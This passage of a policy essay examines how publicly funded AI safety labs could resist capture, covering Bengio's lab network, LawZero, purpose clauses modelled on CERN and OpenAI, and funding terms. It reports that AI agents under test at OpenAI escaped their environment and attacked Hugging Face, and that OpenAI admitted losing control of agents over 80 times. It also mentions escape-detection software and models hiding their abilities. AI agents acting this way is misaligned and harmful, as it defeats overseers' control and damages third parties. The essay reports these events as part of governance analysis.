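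These replies reduce the problem without removing it. China would receive some safety methods but would have no say over the labs and no access to the defensive systems. A bloc is still better than a single government, because its members disagree and any of them could expose a plan to misuse the research. That protection is strong where the members' interests conflict, such as in trade, but weak where they agree, which is most likely when they face a common enemy.

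Their security agencies make this harder. Bengio wants the labs to coordinate closely with these agencies, which is sensible because the agencies understand the threats and would have to put the defences into use. But security agencies are the part of government with the most interest in military advantage. If the research is classified, they may decide who can work on it and who can see the results. A lab would be safer dealing with the agencies of several countries, because no single agency could then quietly set its agenda, though the lab would still have to accept whatever all of them wanted.

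### One lab or several

Bengio sees having several labs partly as insurance. If one country's democracy collapsed, or one lab accidentally created a rogue AI, the other labs would have similarly powerful systems to respond with. He also thinks research goes better when groups try different approaches and compete a little but share their progress. He notes that deep learning itself came mainly from just a few labs. The statement to the American committee adds that a network could hire talented people outside the United States and deploy defences in more countries.

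More labs also mean more places from which dangerous work can leak. To compare this risk with the risk of capture, suppose, using invented figures, that over ten years each lab has a 20% chance of capture and a 5% chance of a serious leak, and that what happens at one lab doesn't affect the others.

| Number of labs | Chance of capture at every lab | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
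| 2 | 4% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 22.6% |

If p is the chance of capture at each lab and q the chance of a leak, then with n labs the chance that all are captured is pⁿ (middle column) and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ (right-hand column). The second lab provides most of the protection against capture, while each extra lab adds nearly as much risk of a leak as the one before. If a leak and the loss of the last honest lab are equally bad, two labs are best on these figures. A single lab is best only if a leak is more than about 3.4 times as bad as losing the last honest lab.

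The right number of labs therefore depends on what they hold. A leak from a testing lab such as AISI might reveal a way round a chatbot's safeguards, which would be serious, but the developer could probably repair the flaw. A leak from one of Bengio's labs might let a thief run a superhuman AI, which could be the catastrophe the network exists to prevent. The case for several labs is strong for testing and ordinary safety research, but much weaker for building very powerful systems.

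Bengio would answer that the remaining labs could fight the stolen system with AI that is at least as capable. That might work against a computer virus, since defenders can send out a repair quickly. The argument is less convincing for a biological virus. A criminal with a stolen AI might release a pathogen in a day, but a lab with an equally capable AI would still have to wait for factories to make the vaccine.

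The calculation also assumes that the labs fail independently, which is less likely if they share their work as planned. If each lab holds everyone's secrets, a thief can pick the one with the worst security. Labs that use the same methods or rely on the same company's test logs can also make the same mistakes. Bengio wants sharing because it speeds up research, but some labs should probably develop their tests without seeing the others' until they have results to compare.

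The umbrella organisation creates a similar difficulty. In Bengio's plan, it would coordinate the labs, set their governance and safety standards, and perhaps pool their computing and part of their money. If someone has a 5% chance of capturing this organisation and, through it, every lab, adding more labs can't reduce the chance that all of them are captured below 5%. Bengio opposes putting all the labs under "a single strong-handed authority", yet the organisation has to be strong enough to enforce the ban on seeking dominance. One compromise would be to let it inspect the labs and enforce that ban but not choose their projects or approve their findings.

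The other argument for a single lab is cost. A budget that buys one large computer may buy only five small ones, and some experiments need the large one. Five labs could largely solve this by taking turns on a shared computer, but they would then all depend on the same machine. They would also still need five sets of managers, buildings and security guards. Some duplication is useful, however, because a second team that repeats an experiment without knowing the first team's answer can catch errors that colleagues in the same building might miss.

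Competition between the labs could also tempt researchers to skip checks to publish or report first. The temptation should be smaller than in industry, where billions of dollars can depend on a release date. It would grow if the umbrella organisation based funding on how impressive each lab's results were.

### From countermeasures to a public good

In 2023 Bengio told the American committee that universities should receive more money for open work on AI safety and governance, while the network separately did classified work on countermeasures. The network's labs would run much like academic ones, except that they would share results only with each other.

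His later writing focuses more on who holds power than on an attack by rogue AI. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, names three dangers: chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. Remedies for some of these dangers make others worse. Restricting AI to a few trusted groups keeps it from terrorists but concentrates power, and giving it to everyone does the reverse. Publicly funded labs under joint control are meant to restrict access without giving the power to one company or country.

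Bengio argues in that essay that the world should manage the most powerful AI as a global public good. In slides for the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that watches for financial crises, he likewise wrote that such systems can't be left to markets and national competition alone. By "public good," Bengio means that AI should serve everyone. Economists use the term more strictly, and AI doesn't fit their definition because the owner of a model can easily refuse to let people use it.

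Bengio has also become more optimistic about solving the technical problem. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research pointed to a solution. LawZero, a non-profit he started in Montréal, is working on that solution. He remains worried about the industry, however, and according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he wants companies, governments and the staff of AI labs to stop developing ever more capable systems.

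### LawZero

LawZero (2025) announced its launch in June 2025 and promised to put safety ahead of commercial imperatives. It is developing a system called Scientist AI, which is supposed to reason openly, answer from evidence and have no goals of its own. One planned use is as a guardrail that monitors AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Bengio had said companies had little reason to build this sort of product. But LawZero also intends Scientist AI to be highly capable and to speed up scientific discovery, so the worry about feeding the race still applies, though less than it would to an autonomous system.

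LawZero's first money came from philanthropists. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) put its launch funding at $30 million, from backers including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and a philanthropic organisation of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. By August the total was more than $35 million, according to Hemmadi's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (2025). At that stage LawZero was a private charity that shared some of the 2023 proposal's aims.

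Public money followed from a diplomatic project between Canada and Germany. *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (Government of Canada, 2025) reports that the two countries' digital ministers agreed to work together on AI and "digital sovereignty". Two months later, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026) listed LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. The Logic reported that Ottawa would back LawZero before anyone had stated an amount.

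On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives the split as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. The Polish broadcaster converts Germany's share to more than C$160 million, which puts the total slightly above the announced maximum. The money will pay for researchers, computing and a new office in Berlin. The sum is large for a safety lab, but Microsoft was spending about as much on AI data centres each day in 2025.

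LawZero now matches some parts of the 2023 proposal well and others hardly at all:

| The 2023 proposal | LawZero in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Non-profit and outside government | Yes |
| Mostly public money | Probably, if both governments pay in full |
| Funding agreed among many democracies | Two democracies |
| Several labs | One, with offices in Montréal and Berlin |
| Umbrella organisation | None |
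| Rules against seeking dominance | None announced |

The board looks reasonably independent of its funders. LawZero (2026) named six directors in January, with Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation, as chair. The others are the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former Rolls-Royce chief executive Sir John Rose, Valérie Pisano and Bengio. None of them represents Canada or Germany. Two former prime ministers, Jacinda Ardern of New Zealand and Stefan Löfven of Sweden, have joined a separate advisory council.

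The board may be less independent of Bengio. Pisano runs Mila, the AI institute that Bengio founded and where LawZero began, and he thanked her for substantially improving the 2023 essay. The directors' priorities for their first year also included raising money, which could make them reluctant to disagree with the governments that provide most of it. No voters or parliaments chose the directors, so LawZero has the independence that Bengio asked for but not the democratic mandate.

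LawZero's exposure to company influence seems small so far. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, is among the donors, and it gains when companies build larger models. Two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C, are to supply the computing power. LawZero didn't disclose the size of NVIDIA's gift, but C$300 million of public money should make it easier to refuse any one donor.

Capture by national governments is a greater risk than capture by companies. LawZero says it became a non-profit to be "insulated from market and government pressures", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. But when ministers announced the money, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke of building AI "on Canadian terms", and its industry minister, Mélanie Joly, spoke of good jobs and competitive industries. Bengio said the funding would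 improve Canada's and Germany's technological sovereignty, though in 2023 he had warned that national interests in economic dominance would conflict with a lab's mission.

Canada and Germany say they want to depend less on foreign technology, which a country can do without gaining power over others. But a minister who has funded a domestic system may later want the country's own companies to get it first, or may object when the lab offers its safety methods to China. There is no sign that either government has made such a demand, but LawZero's January and September announcements mention no rule that would let the lab refuse one.

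## Purpose clauses and what enforces them

A rule that let LawZero refuse an improper demand from a minister would normally go in a purpose clause, the passage in a founding document that states what a body is for and what it may not do. The clause guides staff, and a researcher whose manager tells her to drop an awkward test can point to it. It can also limit what the body may lawfully spend money on, and it gives outsiders a standard to cite in complaints.

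A purpose clause can guide staff even if nobody enforces it, but the other two effects depend on someone having the power to act when the lab ignores the clause.

### Aims that managers can rewrite

Many labs have only a published aim, which a minister or board can rewrite at any time. AISI and Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab are examples, and ministers needed only an announcement to turn the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. A published aim still has some use, because journalists can embarrass a minister by comparing the old version with the new.

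The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* compared the mission statements on the tax forms of OpenAI's non-profit. The 2023 version described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The form covering 2024 left out "safely".

But a charity's legal purpose is in its certificate of incorporation, and a tax form only describes it. OpenAI has promised California that it will keep the mission in its certificate. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes that mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, including through its "safe development and distribution". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. So the deletion may reflect the managers'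 priorities, but it probably didn't change their legal duties.

### Four ways to bind a lab

A founder can make a purpose binding through charity law, a statute, the conditions of a grant or a treaty. The examples in the table are English charity law, a British statute and the treaty that established CERN.

| Means | Who can change the purpose | Who can complain |
|---|---|---|
| Charity law | Members with 75% of the votes cast, if the Charity Commission consents | Anyone, to the Commission; the Attorney General or people with a close interest, in court |
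| Statute | Parliament, by a simple majority in each house | Anyone with a sufficient interest, by asking a court for judicial review |
| Grant conditions | The funder and the lab, by agreement | Usually only the funder |
| Treaty | Every member state, in writing | Member states, if necessary at the International Court of Justice |

Grant conditions are the weakest protection against capture by a national government, because the government that enforces them may be the one trying to control the lab. They could still stop a lab from doing favours for a company. A statute protects a lab from a minister who acts alone, but a government with a parliamentary majority can usually amend the statute.

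Charity law gives enforcement to someone other than the funder, often a state attorney general in the United States. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", so enforcement on their behalf depends on one state official's willingness to act.

A treaty is the hardest to change. When CERN wanted a second laboratory, its members amended the founding convention instead of creating another organisation, according to a document of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives. Although the states had already agreed in principle, the amendments that CERN's council recommended in December 1967 did not take effect until January 1971. That three-year delay is tolerable for a particle accelerator, but it is about as long as AISI has existed.

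The treaty also allows only states to bring a dispute. A physicist who thought that a CERN experiment served an army could tell the press or her own government, but that government may be reluctant to take a friendly country to court over a laboratory.

### CERN's Article II

Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) is probably the best existing model for an international lab's purpose clause.

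CERN provides for "collaboration among European States", which rules out running it for one country or a company, although the phrase leaves out the rest of the world.

CERN's research must be "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", which keeps it from working on reactors and bombs. CERN may also do work "essentially related" to such research, such as developing the magnets and computers its physicists need, but someone has to decide what counts as essentially related.

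CERN shall have "no concern with work for military requirements". "No concern" is broad, and presumably covers hosting or advising on such work as well as paying for it. But the rule covers only work done for the military, so CERN doesn't break it if the military later finds a use for a published paper. Its physicists therefore don't have to predict every use of a discovery.

Finally, CERN's results must be "published or otherwise made generally available". This also helps enforce the military exclusion, because armies rarely pay for research that their enemies can read. The duty applies to CERN's own results, but member states can still withhold their own information if they think sharing it would harm their security.

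The rest of the article confines CERN to a list of activities, chiefly running accelerator laboratories and organising scientific cooperation. Within that list, two-thirds of all the member states can approve a new programme, such as building a new machine. Starting a weapons programme would require amending the treaty, which any one member could block. A separate article bars CERN from accepting gifts with conditions that conflict with its purposes.

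The sentence on military work and publication has the same wording in the current version as in the original text, which Britain's foreign ministry published in its treaty series (FCDO, 1960).

### What would carry over to AI

CERN's military exclusion would carry over fairly well, because it depends on whom the work is for, but its duty to publish would not, because safety research can also help attackers. A developer needs AISI's anthrax prompts to fix its chatbot, but a terrorist could use them too. A program that finds software flaws likewise helps whoever runs it first, whether they want to fix the flaws or exploit them. CERN rarely has this problem, because more exact particle measurements are seldom useful for an attack.

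An AI lab must keep some results secret because they would help an attacker, so it can't prove that it isn't working for an army by publishing everything. It could instead publish all findings except those details, and let a reviewer from outside the funding government read the rest. But the reviewer would need a security clearance from a government.

"Pure scientific" wouldn't carry over at all. AI safety research is meant to be practical.

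### OpenAI's purpose and its price

The fullest test of a purpose clause in AI comes from a private body, OpenAI. It began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit that was supposed to make its findings public and royalty-free. In 2018 it added a charter of principles, including a pledge to stop competing with and start helping a safety-minded rival that got close to AGI first. The following year it created the for-profit subsidiary described earlier. Microsoft invested $1 billion but got no seat on the non-profit's board, which remained in charge on paper.

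In practice OpenAI's board struggled to use its power. It dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but he soon returned and new directors took over. Engadget's *Labor and nonprofit coalition calls on California AG to stop OpenAI* describes them as friendlier to the company's for-profit goals. In late 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business.

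OpenAI's first plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated. A coalition of non-profits and trade unions petitioned Bonta to step in. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions", but the company dropped the plan that year. Delaware says it did so after both attorneys general prompted it.

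In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a revised plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, in which the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the shares. Microsoft has roughly 27%, according to Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of the conditions:

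- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them.
- The company has the same mission as the Foundation and can't change it without the Foundation's written approval.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model, and its chair may not sit on the company's board.
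- The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission.
- A San Francisco court settles disputes about the agreement.

These are strong terms for a company that needs to please investors, but they have gaps. The attorney general must be notified of a change but can't veto it, so he might have three weeks to prepare a lawsuit. Neither the notice rule nor the list of changes that need the Foundation's approval mentions the 2018 charter. And the Foundation keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board is allowed to give up.

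Most of that board's members also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, counts only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who don't. One of them, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding such a director, so OpenAI met the agreed minimum. But if the company asks to change its mission, nine of the 11 people deciding for the Foundation will also be directors of the company.

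The enforcers had interests of their own. The memorandum opens with passages about jobs and tax revenue, and California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists a promise to stay in California among the concessions Bonta had won. He may be protecting humanity's interest in a charity, but he depends on Californians for re-election, which tempts him to favor them. A host state that enforced an international lab's purpose would face the same temptation to favor its own people.

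### Musk's lawsuit and California's

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024 to enforce its purpose. He claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use property for a stated charitable purpose. OpenAI replied in a court filing that there was no such trust and that he had no right to sue over one (OpenAI, 2025).

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers strongly indicated that she would be inclined to block OpenAI's original plan if a trust existed, Fortune (2025) reported. But she called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, and refused to stop the conversion before a trial. In January 2026 she let the claim go to a jury.

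The trial lasted three weeks, and the jury deliberated for about 90 minutes. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, because he had known about the conduct by 2021. The limit for such a claim is three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The trial therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had violated its charitable purpose. The jury's verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it, and Musk said he would appeal.

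Time limits on lawsuits work better for sudden thefts than for gradual drift. An outsider who sues at the first sign of drift may have too little evidence, but waiting until the change is obvious may make the suit too late. Musk was also poorly placed to defend the mission because he owned a competing AI company. Still, his suit might have forced changes that the attorneys general had chosen not to demand. In April 2026, OpenAI warned both attorneys general that the case could undermine their October agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Calls For Investigation Into Musk By California, Delaware*.

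The agreements didn't end official scrutiny of OpenAI. In June, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company over user safety, data practices and child protection. It had just filed confidentially to go public. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that California and Delaware had both issued subpoenas, a year after Delaware approved the restructuring.

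On 16 November 2026 California sued both the Foundation and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

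The suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta could have brought either claim against a company with no charitable mission. He may have chosen them because it's easier to prove that a company made misleading statements than that it failed to benefit humanity. The safety committee has authority over how models are developed as well as whether they are released, so on paper it could have demanded safer testing before July.

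OpenAI's purpose clause had the most effect when the company wanted to restructure and two officials could object. It seems to have affected daily decisions about testing much less. A public lab may never need permission for a major restructuring, since ministers can change it through budgets and instructions. Its founders could create similar opportunities to enforce its purpose by requiring an outside body to approve each new research programme, much as CERN's members do.

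The case is weaker evidence of how well a clause would resist ministers. The pressure on OpenAI came from investors, and the attorneys general didn't depend on the company for money or appointments. A minister who funds a lab might also appoint its regulator. A lab with AISI's budget of £66 million a year also couldn't fight a long court case as easily as a company worth $852 billion.

### A model clause

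A purpose clause for a publicly funded AI safety lab might read:

> The Laboratory exists to protect people in all countries from serious harm caused by advanced AI. It may test AI systems, research ways to make them safer and share what it learns. It shall choose systems to test by the harm they are likely to cause, whoever made them, and shall publish its reasons. It shall do no work for military requirements. It shall offer its results and products to all comparable users on the same terms, except that it may withhold dangerous details and may first warn those who can repair a flaw. It shall own no part of a business whose systems it might test. Changing this clause requires three-quarters of the board, six months' public notice and the consent of a regulator independent of the funders. Anyone may complain to the regulator, which shall publish a reasoned answer.

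Suppose ministers ask the lab to test only models made by their country's rivals. The lab can refuse because it has to choose models by likely harm. A minister could instead send it an intelligence assessment that ranks foreign models as the most dangerous. "Likely harm" is broad enough to let the lab act on that assessment, but the lab would have to publish its reasons. It would struggle to explain why it had ignored a domestic chatbot with 40 million users to test a foreign one with 40,000. A narrower rule, such as one test a year for every developer, would prevent this, but it would also force the lab to spend weeks on harmless systems even when a dangerous one needed testing.

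Next, an air force asks the lab to make the AI in its armed drones harder to hijack. The lab must refuse because this is work for military requirements, even though a hijacked drone could kill the people the lab exists to protect. A ban on only offensive work would let the lab help, but a drone that the enemy can't hijack is a better weapon, and most armies describe what they do as defence. The stricter wording is probably still the better choice, because the air force can hire someone else.

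The clause is harder to apply if the air force and several hospitals use the same commercial model. If the lab finds a way to hijack that model, it can tell the developer, whose fix will protect them all. The work would be for the air force if the air force paid for the study, wrote the specification and saw the results first, but not merely because the air force benefits. Bengio's proposed labs, which would develop defences in close coordination with security agencies, might have trouble operating under this clause.

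Finally, the lab writes software that detects when AI agents try to escape a test environment. An investor offers the lab £50 million and a 20% stake in a new company in return for exclusive rights to the software. The money would fund a lab of AISI's size for about nine months, and the director argues that it would pay for more safety research. OpenAI had a similar reason for creating its subsidiary. The model clause forbids the exclusive deal, and it also forbids the stake if the lab might later test the new company's systems.

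The lab could still sell the software to everyone at one price. At £5 million a copy, though, "the same terms" would suit Microsoft much better than a small developer, so the regulator should be able to examine prices. The software might also go unused, because turning research code into a reliable product is expensive and an investor may not pay for it if competitors can sell the same thing.

The clause's largest gap is that it doesn't define "advanced AI". A founder who had written "chatbots" in 2023 might have kept the lab from studying the agents that attacked Hugging Face. At the other extreme, OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity was broad enough to remain in place as it changed from a small non-profit into one of the world's most valuable companies. CERN fixes its purposes and lets its members revise its programmes. An AI lab could do the same, with its board revising a list of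 systems and dangers to study each year. The board could add biological design tools one year and drop them the next, but it couldn't use the list to permit military work.

How much protection the amendment rule gives depends on who appoints the board. If one minister appoints all its members, a three-quarters majority is no obstacle, and the regulator's consent is the only remaining check.

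## Who pays and on what terms

A regulator can stop a lab's board from changing its purpose clause, but it cannot make a ministry renew a grant. A funder that dislikes a lab's work can therefore let the money run out without changing the clause. It may not need to, because a director who knows the terms of her funding can usually guess which projects would put it at risk and may avoid them.

### How money steers without orders

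Longer grants reduce the share of time a lab's director spends being cautious about renewal. Suppose she avoids controversy for the nine months before her ministry decides on the next grant. She is then cautious 75% of the time with one-year grants and 15% of the time with five-year grants. The nine months are invented, but if she is cautious for c months before each decision and a grant lasts T months, the share is c ÷ T, which falls as grants get longer.

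Earmarks restrict what a lab can study by leaving little money for other work, even when no funder forbids a topic. Imagine a lab with £20 million a year, of which funders have earmarked £16 million for 16 projects. Each project also needs £200,000 of management, legal advice and office space that its funder won't cover. That takes £3.2 million from the lab's £4 million of core funding, so the researchers can spend only £800,000, or 4% of the budget, on whatever they think most urgent.

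Under matched funding, a government adds £1 for every £1 from outside, so the outside funder decides how twice its own contribution is spent. If a company offers £5 million for research on chatbots that flatter their users and nothing for research on models that hide their abilities, the first subject gets £10 million and the second gets nothing. Ministers like matching because it shows that someone else values the work. Outside funding is a less reliable test of value for safety research than for a commercial product, because companies underpay for safety research.

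A funder can also release a grant in stages, with each further payment depending on the lab passing a review. This protects taxpayers from a failing project, but it rewards work that looks good by the review date. A donor can supply goods or services instead of cash, which steers the lab towards projects that use them.

### Who can cut the money

How much these terms matter depends on who can stop the money and how quickly.

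| Arrangement | Example | Who can cut it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | CAISI | Congress | Within a year |
| Multi-year budget | AISI's £240 million settlement | Ministers | Usually at the next spending review |
| Pooled fund | The Alignment Project | Each contributor, for its own share | When its pledge ends |
| Staged grant | UKRI's two AI research labs | The funder | At the next review |
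| Industry levy | Britain's Financial Conduct Authority | Parliament or the body that sets the fee | Months or years |
| Endowment | An invested fund owned by a charity | No funder, if the gift is irrevocable | Not applicable |
| Supply in kind | Credits for the AI Biosecurity Lab | The supplier | Possibly at once, depending on the contract |

Multi-year budgets can be cut before they end. A British spending settlement is a plan rather than a contract, so ministers can revise it when they need money elsewhere. Pooled funds protect a lab if one contributor changes its mind, though less so if votes are weighted by contribution. They give little protection if all the contributors lose interest together.

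A levy is compulsory, so a company can't stop paying because it dislikes a report. The rate could be tiny, since about 0.11% of the $80 billion that Microsoft expected to put into data centres in one year would cover AISI's budget. But companies can still lobby over the terms. Every five years, the US Congress has to renew the fees that drug companies pay for reviews of their products, and the Food and Drug Administration negotiates with the industry before each renewal. A levy for an AI lab would be safer with a permanent formula.

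### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The AI Biosecurity Lab combines public cash with in-kind contributions from AI companies. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (24 October 2026) sets out the contributions. Alongside the government's £100 million, OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

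The companies could therefore supply £200 million of a nominal £300 million, or two-thirds. If Anthropic gave nothing, OpenAI alone would still supply half. The government gave no time period for its £100 million (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*), so the lab's annual budget is unknown.

The lab's mission is to strengthen biosecurity "by harnessing frontier AI", the kind of product that its two largest private supporters, OpenAI and Anthropic, sell. It will start by trying to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. These aims are worthwhile, and they suit the two companies because neither aim requires the lab to find out whether their models would help someone make a pathogen. AISI does such tests, though, and the new lab's wider remit includes biological risks that AI makes worse.

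This choice of tasks reduces the conflict of interest, since the lab will have fewer chances to embarrass its supporters. It could still distort the research. A biologist with unrestricted money might conclude that better ventilation in hospitals would save more lives than another AI model. At the AI Biosecurity Lab, she would have to pay for that work from the government's third of the budget while credits for the model went unused.

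There are good reasons to accept the companies' offer. The lab can't study the uses of the best models without access to them, and only a few companies make them. Two rival suppliers are also better than one. The Cabinet Office also plans to include Google DeepMind, which will join research projects and may provide access to its models, and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models for biology. OpenAI and Anthropic have a real interest in preventing biological attacks too, if only because an attack that used their products would badly hurt their business.

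Much depends on the lab's governance, which was still vague at the launch. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities. The government hadn't yet named a director or the committee's members, and it left open whether employees of OpenAI or Anthropic could join. It also set no rules for conflicts of interest and didn't explain what would happen to the credits if the lab criticised a company that supplied them.

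The companies and the government already have close ties. Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and was previously the prime minister's AI adviser, welcomed the lab on the company's behalf (Reid 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). His welcome isn't evidence of a bad deal, but someone without ties to either side should probably review the contract.

### Why credits differ from cash

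Credits can buy only the donor's own product. They can't pay a virologist or rent a laboratory, so the government's £100 million must cover all of those costs unless another donor contributes cash. A manager with £2 of credits for every £1 of cash will prefer projects that need a lot of computing and few people.

The face value of the credits can also exceed what they cost the company. Suppose the company spends 30p (an invented figure) to provide model use with a list price of £1. A gift of £100 million in credits then costs it £30 million, or less if the lab doesn't use them all. If the lab would have spent only £20 million of its own money on model use, the other £80 million in credits is worth less to the lab than its face value.

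The companies' share of the AI Biosecurity Lab's funding therefore depends on how one values the credits. This table counts all £200 million as credits, though part of it is access and support.

| Value of £1 of credits | Companies' contribution | Companies' share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| £1.00 | £200 million | 67% |
| £0.50 | £100 million | 50% |
| £0.25 | £50 million | 33% |
| £0.10 | £20 million | 17% |

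If credits with a list price of £1 are worth £v, they make up 200v ÷ (100 + 200v) of the lab's funding. Taxpayers are the main funders only if credits are worth less than half their list price.

Credits that cost a company little can still give it influence over the lab. If the lab builds its software around one company's model and then loses the credits, it has to buy them at list price or rebuild the software. Replacing either company's full contribution at list price would take the government's entire £100 million. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* puts Anthropic's operating expenses last year at more than $12 billion, so even at face value the company's gift is worth only about 1% of that.

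A supplier also keeps some control over what it has given. It can withdraw an old model during a study, which makes the experiment hard to repeat, or change the filters that determine which biological questions the model will answer. Unless the contract forbids it, the supplier may also be able to see what the researchers ask. A good contract would specify in advance how much the supplier will give, keep old models available until studies finish, and allow the supplier to cut the lab off only for misuse. Better still, the company could give cash and let the lab choose its own models.

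### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, AISI's grant programme for alignment research, takes money and computing resources from companies. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had more than £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government hasn't published the shares of the other companies, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Anthropic and Amazon's contributions include computing resources, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

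The remaining backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies, two British public research funders, and several philanthropic and investment funds. This mix makes it hard for any one company to dictate terms, but outsiders cannot work out the companies' combined share without the missing figures.

Companies don't choose which projects get grants. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round, which drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI judged each application on criteria such as relevance, feasibility and innovation, and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, 60 of which won funding. In a statement quoted by Business Today (2026), OpenAI said its money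 would not influence this process.

That seems a reasonable reply to the worry that a donor will pick its friends, but it doesn't address the earlier choice of topics. The Alignment Project's website lists seven expert advisers who "will guide the direction and research focus". One is Zico Kolter, whom Transformer described at the launch as an OpenAI board member. Another, Sydney Levine, is a researcher at Google DeepMind.

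A third adviser is Bengio, whose LawZero won one of the first grants. An adviser who helps set the topics may favour his own field even if he does not judge applications, and this can happen in a fund with no company money. Few people understand the subject, so a complete ban on such ties would probably exclude some of the best advisers. AISI could publish advisers' interests and record who left the room for which decisions.

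OpenAI's gift gives the company little leverage over AISI itself. The £5.6 million equals about 8% of AISI's annual budget, and it goes to outside researchers. If OpenAI withdrew its funding, AISI would have less money for grants but could still afford to test OpenAI's models.

### UKRI's two labs

Two new university labs show how a public funder can also tightly control the labs it funds. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British government's main research-funding body, announced them in June 2026. The University of Oxford leads BOLD, and University College London leads SOFAIR. The labs do general AI research rather than safety research, and their aims include open-source systems that run on ordinary hardware.

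The labs will share up to £60 million over six years, according to the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. But UKRI said it would first give each lab about £8 million and release the rest after an assessment in autumn 2026, so nearly three-quarters of the money depends on a review only a few months after the launch. At that stage a reviewer can judge plans and hiring but hardly any research, so the review is more useful for stopping a badly organised lab than for rewarding a good one.

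A review like this gives UKRI a chance to ask for changes. UKRI has put pressure on the Alan Turing Institute, which it funds, so a director might take even a mild suggestion seriously. Staged funding would be safer for an AI safety lab if the funder set the criteria before the grant began and an outside panel applied them. The panel could then judge whether a lab's tests worked, regardless of whether ministers liked the results. Some earmarks in the same grants look harmless. For example, UKRI reserved £2 million at each lab to support at least ten doctoral students, which limits how the lab spends the money without restricting the students' findings.

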